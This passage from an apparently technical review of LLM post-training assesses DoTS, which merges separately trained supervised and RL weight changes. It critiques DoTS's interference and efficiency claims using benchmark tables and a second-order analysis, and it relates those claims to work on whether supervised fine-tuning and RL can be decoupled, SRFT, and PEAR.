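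Yuan and colleagues also report that the two vectors have opposite signs for 44.9% of the weights, which they call severe interference, although unrelated vectors would have opposite signs for about 50%. When they kept only the largest 10% of entries in each vector, the figure fell to 7.1% of the remaining RL entries, but entries set to zero by pruning have no sign and so can't conflict. Keeping a random 10% of the supervised entries would have reduced the figure to about 5%.

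The combined model still did well. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Supervised training alone | 44.1 |
| RL alone | 45.5 |
| RL with an added likelihood loss | 40.1 |
| Supervised training, then RL | 48.2 |
| LUFFY | 49.2 |
| DoTS | 49.3 |
| DoTS without pruning | 49.1 |
| DoTS with both coefficients at 1 | 47.8 |

Pruning barely changed the average, which is further reason to doubt that opposite signs were the obstacle. The lead over sequential training is also fragile. When Yuan and colleagues varied how many hard questions they excluded from the coefficient search, the score ranged from 47.7 to 49.3, with the published setting tied for the best. Joint training scored worst here, but HPT reached 52.7 with the same base model in its developers' tests.

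DoTS used 20 GPU-hours, about 3% of what LUFFY used, and LUFFY needed the least compute of the combined methods compared. The DoTS figure excludes training the two source models, and the supervised one alone took 192 GPU-hours. DoTS therefore saves this compute only for developers who already have both models.

The result also depends on the source models. With Llama-3.1-8B, combining a weak supervised model with an RL model gave 9.9, barely above the 8.6 of RL alone. The combination reached 22.6 when the supervised model had also trained on harder problems and scored 17.3 alone.

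### Whether the two stages can be separated

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that supervised fine-tuning and RL cannot be decoupled in either order without worsening the objective trained first. RL after supervised fine-tuning raises the likelihood loss, and supervised fine-tuning after RL lowers the reward.

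If the first stage has reached its optimum, no later change can improve its objective, so some loss on it is unavoidable. That loss can be tiny, as in the one-weight model of InstructGPT's training, if the second stage moves the weights in directions that barely affect the first objective. If the first stage stopped early, as it usually does in practice, the second stage could improve both objectives.

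DoTS makes a different assumption. For any measure of performance $J$, with $H_J$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, the effect of adding both weight changes is approximately

$$\Delta J(\tau_S+\tau_R)\approx\Delta J(\tau_S)+\Delta J(\tau_R)+\tau_S^{\!\top}H_J\,\tau_R.$$

Adding separately trained changes works well if the last term is small or positive. A cosine of zero between the changes does not ensure this. For example, if $J=-w_1w_2$ and both weights start at zero, the changes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are orthogonal and neither alone affects $J$, but together they lower it by 1.

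The success of DoTS is compatible with the conclusions of Niu and colleagues, who ask whether a later stage damages the objective of an earlier one, while Yuan and colleagues measure accuracy on mathematics. A combined model can answer more questions correctly than either the supervised model or the RL model, even if it has a higher likelihood loss than the first and a lower training reward than the second. DoTS also keeps the objectives separate only during training, because it chooses the two coefficients by testing the combined model.

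*SRFT* (2025) reports that supervised training after RL gave worse results than the reverse order on every benchmark. The policy's entropy levelled off after about 90 steps of the supervised stage, which the paper takes as a sign that RL had made the model less able to learn from further training.

The stages can interact even in the better order. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model that scores higher after supervised training can perform much worse after identical RL than one that scored lower. The paper attributes this to the difference between the demonstrations and the text the policy produces during RL. Its remedy, PEAR, uses importance ratios to reweight the likelihood loss during the supervised stage. After RL, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in eight attempts was up to 30 percentage points higher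 with PEAR than with ordinary supervised training.
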